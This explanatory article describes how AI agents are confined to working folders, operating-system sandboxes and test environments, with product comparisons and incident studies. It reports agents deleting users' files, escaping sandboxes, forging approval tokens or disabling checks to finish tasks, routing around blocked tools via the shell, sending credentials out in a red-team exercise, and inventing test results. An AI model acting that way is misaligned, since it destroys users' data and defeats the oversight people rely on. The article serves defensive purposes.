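# Confining AI agents to working folders and test environments before production access

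## What the practice is and why instructions alone are not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, over many steps. People can limit the damage an agent can do in two ways. They can restrict it to a working folder, where a person has put the files the task needs. They can also restrict it to a test environment until a person has checked the result. A test environment is a copy or imitation of a live system, where mistakes should have no outside effect. Engineers call the live systems and data that customers or an organisation depend on "production".

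People used working folders and test environments before AI agents existed. These practices matter more now because agents have access to people's computers and companies' live systems, and some have reportedly deleted users' files and, at the company PocketOS, a production database.

### An assistant that sorts invoices

A small firm might ask an agent to sort 300 supplier invoices and enter them in its accounts system. The language model inside the agent produces only text. A program around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions and applies any permissions the firm has set.

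Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the work as a loop. The harness sends the model a list of messages containing the user's request, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. If the model's reply requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the list and sends the longer list back. This continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit. For the invoices, the model might request tools to list the files, open a scanned page, and then write a supplier's name and an amount into a spreadsheet. Nobody wrote those steps down beforehand. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines an agent by this ability to work out for itself how to reach a goal instead of following a fixed script as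 an ordinary program does.

Because of the loop, the user's instructions and everything the agent reads end up in the same list. A fraudster could send the firm an invoice containing an instruction in tiny white type to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent might follow it. This is an example of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material an agent reads and the agent may follow them instead of its user's.

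The loop also provides a point where an agent's actions can be blocked. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* points out that the model affects the world only through the harness, so an agent without a file-writing tool cannot write files. This holds only if no other tool, such as a command line, can write them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) uses "execution boundary" for the line between a model's decision and the resulting event in the world, and describes it as the only place where enforcement is possible.

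With the practice in place, a bookkeeper copies the firm's 300 invoices into a working folder and leaves the originals where they are. The agent runs in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, change or contact. It can see the folder and a test copy of the accounts system with no link to the bank. The agent renames the files, builds a table of suppliers and amounts, and posts the entries to the test copy. The bookkeeper compares the totals with the paper invoices, opens a sample and looks closely at anything odd. The bookkeeper loads the entries into the real accounts only after these checks, using a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to a system) that the agent has never held.

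If the agent mistakes 40 genuine invoices for duplicates and deletes them, the firm loses only copies. If it reads every amount in pence as pounds, the errors affect only a test ledger, and the bookkeeper has a good chance of noticing them.

### How likely, and how bad

The risk of such a job depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The most damage an agent could do with the access it has is called its blast radius. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) bases its argument on this distinction. Better training has steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius grows with every increase in ability and access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026, that access was routine.

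The two parts combine in the expected loss. If failure *i* has probability $p_i$ and costs $L_i$, then

$$E[\text{loss}] = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

The invented figures below cover three ways one batch of invoices might go wrong. The £500 is the cost of discarding and redoing the work.

| Failure | Probability per batch | Loss with full access | Loss inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent corrupts the live ledger | 0.001 | £200,000 | £500 |
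| Agent sends supplier bank details to an outsider | 0.0005 | £100,000 | £500 |
| Agent gives the batch wrong tax codes | 0.02 | £500 | £500 |

With full access, the expected loss is £200 + £50 + £10 = £260 a batch. Inside the boundary the agent errs just as often, but the expected loss falls to £0.50 + £0.25 + £10 = £10.75. The firm could get the same result from better behaviour alone only if the agent made each kind of error about 24 times less often. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the wrong tax codes, a mistake the agent can make without leaving its folder.

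The average also doesn't show how likely a small firm is to suffer a £200,000 loss, which might close it. If each batch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the live ledger, the chance of corrupting it at least once over 1,000 independent batches is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

Real boundaries leak, of course. If the boundary gives way in a fraction *q* of the cases that test it, and *C* is the capped loss, then the expected loss becomes

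$$\sum_i p_i\left[(1-q)\min(L_i, C) + q L_i\right]$$

At *q* = 0.01 this comes to about £13.24, so even an imperfect boundary keeps most of the benefit. But *q* varies with how well somebody built the boundary and how hard and skilfully the agent, or someone steering it, tries to get past it.

### Where failures come from

Anthropic sorts the risks into three kinds. One is user misuse, where a person directs the agent to do harm, through malice or carelessness. For example, a hurried bookkeeper might tell the agent to switch off a duplicate-payment check that keeps getting in the way.

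Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, for example, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four deleted the credentials. Anthropic expects this kind of risk to change as models improve. Weaker models misread situations, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

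The remaining kind is attack from outside, through prompt injection or ordinary hacking of the software around the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical case close to the invoice example. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all the agent's access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, which appear in the logs as the actions of a trusted agent.

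A boundary works the same way against a careless user, a model that improvises, and a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice. If the credential for the firm's bank never enters the sandbox, none of them can cause it to leak from there.

### Telling, watching and preventing

The firm could keep its agent from paying anyone by writing "do not make payments" in its instructions. It could have the bookkeeper approve or refuse each action through an approval prompt. Or it could give the agent no access to the bank.

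Telling an agent its limits does help. Qu and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the request said what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request left this out and in 0.0% when it was included. But people rarely list everything that is off limits, and they may leave out a file that turns out to matter.

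Agents are most likely to break instructions when following them would prevent the agent from reaching its goal. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models tasks they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to release new software to production, but the manager had not issued the required approval token. The agent could forge the token, disable the check, or stop and report the problem. The agents broke the rule in 29.2% of runs. When the harness also pressed them to keep going until the job was done, the figure rose to 58.3%, and the rate for the one commercial model rose from zero to 27.1%. The study used three purpose-built tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary jobs end this way. The increase is still worrying because developers deliberately add that sort of pressure to get more work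 out of agents.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared written instructions with enforcement in software. Three models faced 200 tasks written to tempt them towards tools outside their role. In one example, an analytics agent receives a message from someone who claims to be the finance chief and demands a refund. With written instructions that named the permitted tools and forbade the rest, the models still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of tasks. When a separate program hid the forbidden tools and checked each call, the rate was zero, which the design guaranteed. The setup was harsh, because the models had to pick a tool each time and two of the three were small. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found the same pattern on other tasks. Between 20% and 78% of runs broke rules that ordinary code could have enforced, and enforcing them in code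 did not make the agents less useful.

Newer models do much better at staying in bounds. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Failure rates for particular models go out of date in months, so the case for confinement shouldn't rest on them. A better reason for confinement is that even a perfect test result can't show that a model never fails. If a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so 300 clean trials can't rule out one failure in a hundred. The model may also behave differently on a kind of task that the test left out.

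Reviewing an agent's actions also fails to catch some bad ones. Anthropic found that users accepted roughly 93% of approval prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Its automated alternative uses a second model to screen actions before they run, and catches about 83% of overeager ones. Because about 17% still get through, this screening is useful but a poor sole defence for something like a bank account.

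### Boundary first, then the model

Anthropic therefore recommends containing an agent through its environment first, then steering its behaviour through the model. Training and standing instructions shape what an agent tends to do, but they do not restrict what it is able to do. Attackers need only one success, and on one prompt injection benchmark they succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

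The stronger part of the argument is that harm can look like ordinary work. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of routine-looking instructions. One of the setup steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 repetitions. The request came from the legitimate user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A sandbox would have helped by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outgoing message, while a better-behaved model might not have helped much.

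Anthropic still wants both layers. A boundary doesn't prevent bad work inside the folder, as in the tax-code problem. A boundary tight enough to prevent every harm would also prevent most of the work. For example, Anthropic's most isolated product runs code in a temporary container on the company's own servers, so it can do very little damage, but it also can't touch the user's files. Some jobs have no good boundary, so safety has to depend more on the model's judgement. Another reason for wanting both layers is that a model with no inclination to look for a way out keeps *q* low.

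OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment, meaning training a model to behave as intended, the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. This conflicts with the case for confinement less than it seems to, because OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its own internal systems, and its claim concerns only what the model does of its own accord. A firm that uses an agent to sort invoices also faces risks from careless staff and hostile outsiders. The firm can't retrain the model, but it can decide what goes in the working folder.

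### Older practice

Computer scientists faced this problem when strangers first began sharing computers. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. A cautious customer gives the program access only to the items it needs as input or output, which is how a working folder restricts an AI agent. Lampson noted that the program may still do its job badly or leak the data it legitimately received. Bad work shows up in the results, but a leak generally leaves no sign, so the bookkeeper who can find a wrong total in the test ledger will probably never see that a supplier's bank details were leaked.

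Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, under which every program and every user has only the permissions the job requires. They meant it chiefly to limit damage from accidents and errors, so it did not depend on suspecting anyone. Operating systems came to enforce similar limits through separate processes and, later, sandboxes. Software teams learned to write code on one system, test it on another and release it to production only after checks, because even competent, honest programmers make mistakes.

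In their guide, the six agencies extend these habits to agents, telling organisations to try agents in sandboxes before production, widen access in phases, and never grant broad or unrestricted access. Pirch and colleagues go further and propose treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, so that security holds whatever the model does. The four agents they examined fell well short of that standard. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who subverted one had a path to the other.

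## How a working folder is enforced

An agent's programs normally run with all the permissions of the person who started it, so putting a set of invoices in a folder doesn't keep the agent there. Other software has to block requests that reach outside the folder.

### The rule

Call the working folder $W$, and let $R$ be a short list of other places that the agent may read but not change. Programs refer to files by path, and a path can mislead, so let $\mathrm{res}(p)$ stand for the file that the operating system actually reaches when a program asks for path $p$. The rule is then:

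$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{permit write}(p) &\iff \mathrm{res}(p) \in W\\
\text{permit read}(p) &\iff \mathrm{res}(p) \in W \cup R\\
\text{permit connect}(d) &\quad \text{for no destination } d
\end{aligned}
$$

Writing includes creating, renaming and deleting. The rule has to cover every program the agent starts, and every program those programs start, because a script can delete files too. In practice $R$ can't be empty, because even a program that renames PDFs is stored outside the folder, along with the libraries it loads, and the agent has to be able to read both.

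Dropping the write condition exposes everything the user can change, including personal photographs and system settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files. Of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a working attack, 42% affected something outside the project: system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets such as passwords in 13%. People rarely report uneventful sessions, so the study can't show how often agents go wrong. It does suggest that a perfect folder boundary would have prevented fewer than half of these cases, because the rest happened inside the project.

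Many products drop the read condition, which can expose private files even though reading doesn't damage them. The bookkeeper's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files, probably contains payroll records, contracts and saved passwords. With the network closed, the agent can't send these to a stranger directly, but it can copy a password into a spreadsheet in $W$ that the bookkeeper later emails to an accountant. The harness also sends what the agent reads to the company that runs the model, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that isolation doesn't change this. Each extra file the agent opens could also contain a prompt injection.

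When both the read and network conditions are in force, a thief must get past two barriers to steal a secret. If each barrier fails in one attempt out of 20 and the failures are independent, a secret gets out in one attempt out of 400, compared with one in 20 if reads are open. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a command that runs outside the sandbox escapes both barriers at once.

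Without the network condition, the agent can send out everything in $W$ and use any credential it finds to act on other people's systems. Anthropic describes file and network restrictions as dependent on each other, because an agent with open network access could send out the user's keys, and an agent that can write anywhere could tamper with system files to give itself network access. The network condition can apply only to the agent's commands, since the harness must still contact the model. Jobs that need more network access usually get an allowlist, which names the only permitted destinations.

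### Following one delete command

In December 2025 Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quoted Claude's diagnosis of how Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. It had run this command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first part of the command tells the computer to delete the listed folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The first three items listed were ordinary folders. The last, `~/`, means the user's entire home directory, and the agent had included it by accident. How much the command deletes depends on how the user has enforced the boundary.

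The user could have written "delete nothing outside the project" in the prompt, but this would probably have made no difference, because the agent didn't intend to delete the home directory. Zhong and colleagues describe another agent that tried to remove a file named `~` and wiped the home directory because the command line expanded the character to that directory's path. In 38 of the 290 reports the model ignored an instruction, and in 28 the harness had dropped the instruction when it condensed the conversation to save space. Newer models still delete directories by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported one case in August 2026.

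A **command filter** compares each command with a list of patterns before the harness runs it. Such a filter can catch an `rm` command aimed at the home directory, and Claude Code now applies its ordinary permission checks to any `rm` command that it recognises as aimed at a critical location. But a filter checks a command's wording, not its effect, so an agent can delete the same files with `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove`, or a script called `cleanup.sh`. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which filters failed this way. In 77 reports, some of which were also among the 52, the agent used the command line to get round limits on the harness's own file tools. For example, when the harness blocked its file-reading tool, the agent could print the same file with `cat`.

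The operating system can enforce a working folder through its kernel, the core that every program must go through to delete a file. The kernel can check each request, whatever command led to it. On macOS, Seatbelt compares each request with a profile of permitted actions. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the disk, in which the working folder is writable and everything else is read-only or missing. Landlock, also on Linux, lets a program permanently restrict its own access to files, and the programs it starts inherit the restriction.

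Under any of these, `rm` deletes the three project folders and then moves on to the home directory, where the kernel blocks it from deleting the photographs and tax returns. But `rm` continues past files it can't delete, and people usually keep their projects somewhere inside the home directory. When `rm` reaches the project, the rule lets it delete the rest, so the user loses the project folder instead of most of the files on the Mac.

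A container gives the agent a separate set of files, including its own home directory, but shares the kernel of the computer it runs on. The user attaches the working folder to the container. Inside the container, `~/` refers to a disposable home directory that normally holds nothing of value. If the working folder is attached outside that directory, the user loses only the three folders named in the command.

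**A virtual machine** imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. This command would do the same damage there as in a container. The added protection matters when an attacker, or a very capable agent, exploits a bug in the kernel. In a container, that could give the intruder access to the user's computer, whereas an intruder in a virtual machine would still have to break out of the imitation hardware. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among the options for Claude Code.

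In a **remote session**, the agent works on someone else's computer, so the command wipes a temporary home directory on a server. Nothing changes on the user's Mac unless the session has a route back to it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one such design, the cloud version of its coding agent Codex, which runs in containers on OpenAI's systems. Codex can use the network while it installs the software a task needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets used in the set-up, and the agent works offline by default.

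This order reflects how hard each boundary is to break, but a careless set-up can reverse it. If a user gives a container write access to the whole home directory, the command can destroy all of it. A plain Seatbelt rule limited to the project would protect most of it.

### What current products enforce

Most products combine several of these methods. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six widely used harnesses:

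| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Built-in rules for filtering commands | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Off until the user turns it on |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, block writing | 120 | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Block | 75 | Off until the user turns it on |
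| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Block | 122 | Off until the user turns it on |

Only two of the six put an operating-system boundary around commands by default. The other four, on their default settings, rely on filters and approval prompts once the agent uses the command line. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation matches the sandbox column for their products. Zhong and colleagues list Landlock as the mechanism behind Codex's Linux sandbox, but OpenAI has since switched to bubblewrap with seccomp, which limits the kinds of request a program can make to the kernel.

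**Codex** comes close to enforcing the folder rule by default. In its workspace-write mode, the agent can change files in the current folder and in temporary folders such as `/tmp`, and its commands have no network access. The agent must ask before going beyond these limits. Some parts of the folder stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's saved history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. The delete command above would therefore leave the history intact, and the user could recover any work saved there. If a folder has no version history, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

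Codex restricts reading less by default. Users can make particular files unreadable, such as those that hold local secrets, but they have to name them, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. The same guide describes a full-access mode that removes the file and network limits. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing a small folder outside a project after asking Codex, in full-access mode, to clean up generated files in the project.

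**Claude Code's** sandbox, once the user turns it on, sets a similar limit on writing. According to Anthropic, commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, and a command that needs a new network address triggers a check. The sandbox covers only commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so hiding a folder in the sandbox settings doesn't hide it from the built-in Read tool, according to a University of Vermont guide. Hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points, and local connectors to other software run with the user's full access. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandboxing program that Anthropic provides. On Windows, the built-in sandbox is available only if the user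 runs Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer. Zed's *Sandboxing* describes the same default for the agent in Zed, a code editor. The likely reason is that programs look up settings and libraries all over the disk, so a short list of readable places would break many of them. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, from the software company makandra, gives settings that hide the home directory, because the company didn't want the agent reading its staff's documents. Anthropic now also offers a single setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories and attached drives outside the working folders.

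A project can carry its own settings file, so a working folder could contain instructions that loosen its own boundary. Claude Code ignores project settings that would switch off the file restrictions. But before version 2.1.285, a project could override a user's personal ban on running commands outside the sandbox. An organisation can enforce that ban centrally, and Claude Code then ignores anything in a project that would loosen the sandbox.

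**Claude Cowork** is Anthropic's agent for general office work, and its users connect folders instead of opening software projects. Anthropic decided that they shouldn't have to judge whether a command was safe, so it first ran Cowork in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the connected folder and a folder of Claude's settings on the disk, and passwords were kept outside the virtual machine.

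Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write with deletion blocked. The bookkeeper could connect the original invoices as read-only and let the agent write its table of suppliers in another folder. Blocking deletion suits a folder that only grows, such as an archive, but it doesn't by itself prevent an agent from emptying a file by overwriting it. In Zhong and colleagues' cases, agents overwrote files in 44% of cases and deleted them in 39%.

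Cowork also prompts the user before it permanently deletes a file. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that this prompt appears in every approval mode, including "Skip all approvals". Anthropic still recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files.

In October 2026 Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on the individual Pro and Max plans to the cloud. Tasks that users had started on their own computers before 6 October still run on those computers. Each cloud session gets an environment on Anthropic's servers that can't reach the user's home or company network and disappears when the session ends. The agent reaches local files through the Claude Desktop app, which gives it access only to the folders the user has connected. If the app is closed, the session can't reach the computer.

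The move further separates the agent's code from the user's machine, so a delete command that runs in the cloud environment can't touch the home directory on a laptop. But the safety of the connected folders now depends on the desktop app checking each request correctly, and the contents of any file the agent opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing. Anthropic says that isolation limits where the code runs, not what Claude can do through the access a user has granted. Cowork can also operate the user's screen directly, without a sandbox.

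### Links that lead out of the folder

The rule uses $\mathrm{res}(p)$ because a path that starts inside $W$ can lead outside it. Suppose the working folder is `/work/invoices`, and it contains a link named `archive` that points to `/home/anna/contracts`. The agent tries to delete `/work/invoices/archive/lease.pdf`. A program that checks only whether the path begins with `/work/invoices` will allow this, and the operating system will then follow the link and delete `/home/anna/contracts/lease.pdf`. The sequence `..`, which means "go up one folder", can also lead outside the working folder. For example, `/work/invoices/../payroll` begins with `/work/invoices` but leads to `/work/payroll`.

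Links in a path can lead outside the working folder, so the check should follow every link first and then test the final location. Cowork does this when deciding whether a path is inside a connected folder. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes the same check for companies that restrict which folders their staff may connect.

An agent that can write to the folder can also get around the check by replacing an ordinary subfolder with a link after the check and before the deletion. Zed deals with this on Linux by opening the file or folder and keeping it open, so that later changes to the path have no effect. It can't guarantee the same for files on a Windows drive accessed through WSL. Zed's developers haven't managed to exploit this weakness, but they warn users when it applies.

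A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had gone through junctions and deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer described this in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the losses.

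Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions. The new script treated them as ordinary folders instead of removing the junctions themselves, so it followed them into the working project and deleted what it found there.

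The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer concluded that the other 48,218 were live. The deletions also damaged the `.git` folder, and no up-to-date copy of the project existed elsewhere. The script had finished by the time the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

A check on the text of the paths would probably have missed all of this, because a path through a junction still begins with the name of the mirror. An operating-system rule that allowed writing only in the mirror should have stopped it, since the kernel would have resolved each path to its real location. But the developer was using Windows, where Claude Code has no built-in sandbox outside WSL2. No version of the folder rule would have helped if the working folder had contained both the mirror and the live project.

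SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment. The developer had a separate folder for testing, but junctions linked it to the live files. Anyone who fills a working folder by copying an existing one should check the copy for links before giving it to an agent.

### What the boundary costs

A tight boundary blocks some legitimate work. Programs read settings from the home directory, and the tools that install software often write to shared folders elsewhere on the disk. Zhong and colleagues' reports include cases where sandboxes stopped agents from running tests, building software and using a graphics processor. Office work has similar problems. In the version of Claude Desktop that companies run through outside providers, the agent's file tools can reach a connected network drive on Windows,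 but its commands can't. If a firm keeps its invoices on such a drive, someone has to copy them to a local folder before the agent can run a script on them.

Most harnesses with a sandbox offer to rerun a blocked command outside it. In Claude Code, the agent looks at why the command failed and may request an unsandboxed retry. In the most cautious modes, the harness either prompts the user or refuses. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs with no prompt. A rule the user wrote for another purpose can also approve the retry. If the user has allowed every `curl` command, which fetches data from the internet, that permission also covers `curl` outside the sandbox.

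The sandbox can therefore depend on a single approval from a tired user. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers of this kind lead users to turn the sandbox off entirely, a form of approval fatigue. Claude Code has a strict mode that removes the option to retry, but users can still exempt particular commands. makandra's settings turn strict mode on and hide the home directory, but exempt every `git` command, which then runs with the user's full access. That may be a sensible compromise for a software team, but it leaves a sizeable gap in the sandbox.

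The first design of Cowork avoided the problem because the agent ran wholly inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond at all, even to help the user fix it. Anthropic therefore moved the part that communicates with the model outside the machine and kept the agent's code inside. It judged the loss of security to be minimal.

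Changing the boundary during a task is difficult too. A program that has given up access under Landlock can't get it back without restarting, and bubblewrap fixes a program's view of the disk when the program starts. The user has to predict what the agent will need or stop and rerun part of the job. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that instead pauses a command when it tries to open an unexpected file and asks the user about it. The user sees the file's path, which is much easier to judge than a long command. In 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and users had to step in less.

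Sandboxes can also fail to start. Recent versions of Ubuntu, a common form of Linux, block a feature that bubblewrap needs until an administrator changes a setting. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, by default it runs commands without one, and Zed may do the same and show a warning. Organisations can make Claude Code exit instead. Anthropic recommends testing the boundary by asking the agent to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. The agent has to run the test, because commands that the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

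In return, people get fewer interruptions. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before each harmless command. This is probably why many developers will accept a sandbox.

Stronger isolation also makes it harder for a company to see what an agent is doing. Many firms install security software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. When Cowork ran in a virtual machine, that software couldn't inspect the activity inside it. Anthropic offered logs that administrators could collect afterwards, but acknowledged that these were no substitute for live monitoring. Cowork now runs the agent's code in the cloud, on computers where firms can't install their own security software. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can stream Cowork events to their monitoring systems, but what a firm can investigate depends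 on what Anthropic records.

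## Damage inside the folder, and how changes can be held back or undone

A folder boundary doesn't protect the files inside the folder. The agent must be able to change those files to do its job, so it can also empty, overwrite or delete them. People can limit this damage by keeping copies, saving a history of each file, or holding the agent's changes apart from the real files until someone accepts them.

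### What 290 reports show about damaged files

The best evidence on how agents damage files comes from Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026. Programmers filed 205 of them as issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the other 85 came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports covered 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

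The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, where harm had occurred, and 49 as exploits, where someone had demonstrated a working attack. The other 83 described a weakness without showing any harm. The researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they compared its labels with their own for the first 100 and reviewed its output by hand.

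The harm figures cover only the incidents and exploits, and each figure leaves out cases where the answer was unknown. Agents overwrote files, sometimes by emptying them or replacing working code with placeholder text. They also deleted files, and they leaked secrets in 17% of cases.

In 68% of cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It apologised in 21% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. Most users noticed the damage at once, but 10% noticed later and 8% never did, typically because an attack had silently sent out their credentials.

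Recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. In the remaining 40%, users couldn't get everything back, with a partial loss in 17% of all cases and a total loss in 23%.

### The most a boundary could have prevented

Harm occurred outside the project in 42% of cases, but this figure overstates what a folder boundary could have prevented, because some of those jobs needed access outside the project. One agent was installing a connector to other software when it corrupted and then deleted the settings file for all the user's connectors. A boundary would have prevented the damage only by blocking the installation, and the user would probably have granted access to the file.

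Users couldn't fully recover in 40% of cases. If that rate also held for the 58% of cases where the harm was inside the project, about 23% of all cases (0.58 × 0.40) would have involved a permanent loss that even a perfect boundary couldn't prevent. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because leaked secrets are impossible to recover and mostly count as harm outside the project, and a software project is more likely than a home directory to have a saved history.

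These percentages come from complaints, which leave out uneventful sessions and are biased in other ways too. People are probably more likely to report a lost drive than a spoiled paragraph, which would inflate the share of permanent losses. Damage that nobody notices isn't reported. GitHub issues make up 71% of the reports, and office workers rarely file them. The counts for each harness also depend on how many people use it and where they complain, so we can't conclude that Claude Code, with 97 reports, is more dangerous than Gemini, with 32.

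Some people do write about uneventful work. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) describes five months in which agents ran commands without asking and never deleted a file against the developer's wishes. When reading about other people's losses, the developer first suspects a bad prompt. But by the 3/*n* rule, five months (about 150 days) without an accident is still compatible with a rate as high as one accident every 50 days. To find the real rate, somebody would have to record every session of a known group of users, including the uneventful ones.

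### Copies and backups

The simplest protection is to give the agent copies, as the bookkeeper does with the 300 invoices, and keep the originals where the agent can't change them. This needs no special software and works no matter how the agent damages the copies.

Copies protect against data loss only if they contain the files' contents. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, Claude Cowork copied a user's documents and then deleted the originals. The contents were in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and the computer held only empty placeholders. Cowork had copied the placeholders, and the user lost 110 legal documents. A person filling a working folder could make the same mistake, so it's worth opening a few copies and comparing their total size with that of the originals.

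Letting an agent set up the backups is also risky. In *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, a complaint on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user says they asked an agent in May 2026 to back up one project every 15 minutes, and it instead moved the entire drive, over 100 GB, into a folder that syncs with the cloud. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but any agent that makes backups needs access to the originals, which the working folder was meant to prevent.

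If the agent can write to the drive that holds a backup, it can delete the backup too. Syncing services are weaker protection than they look because they copy deletions and bad edits to every device, although many keep old versions for a while. The bookkeeper can avoid both problems with a disk that is normally unplugged, or with a backup account whose password the agent never has.

Copying has drawbacks, too. A large project takes time and disk space to copy, and someone has to move the good results back to the original folder. If a colleague corrects an original invoice while the agent is working on the copy, copying the finished folder over the originals will erase the correction.

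### What a saved history misses

Programmers deal with much of this through version control, software that records successive versions of a set of files. In Git, the most common system, a user saves a version by making a "commit", and can later list what changed between two commits or restore an earlier one. If the bookkeeper commits the folder before the agent starts, one command can bring back every file in that commit.

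Git can't restore work that nobody has committed. Zhong and colleagues' reports include a case where Claude Code ran `git reset --hard`, which returns files to a saved version, and erased two days of uncommitted work. In another, it deleted three days of work the user had set aside in Git's temporary store, although the user's written instructions forbade the command.

Git also leaves out some files. Most projects list these in `.gitignore`, and Git's documentation describes them as intentionally untracked. People use the list for passwords, large data files and files that a program can regenerate, so Git normally has no earlier version of them. The `git clean` command removes untracked files, and with the `-x` option it also removes ignored files, so an agent that tidies a project this way deletes files that Git can't restore.

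The Git history sits in the `.git` folder inside the project, where an agent with write access can delete it. One agent meant to clear a build folder but ran `rm -rf` from the top of the project, with the sandbox off. This destroyed `.git` and at least 76 commits that the user hadn't sent to a server. Regularly sending commits to a server protects against this, as long as the agent's credential doesn't let it rewrite the history there. In other reports, agents had overwritten a server's history without permission.

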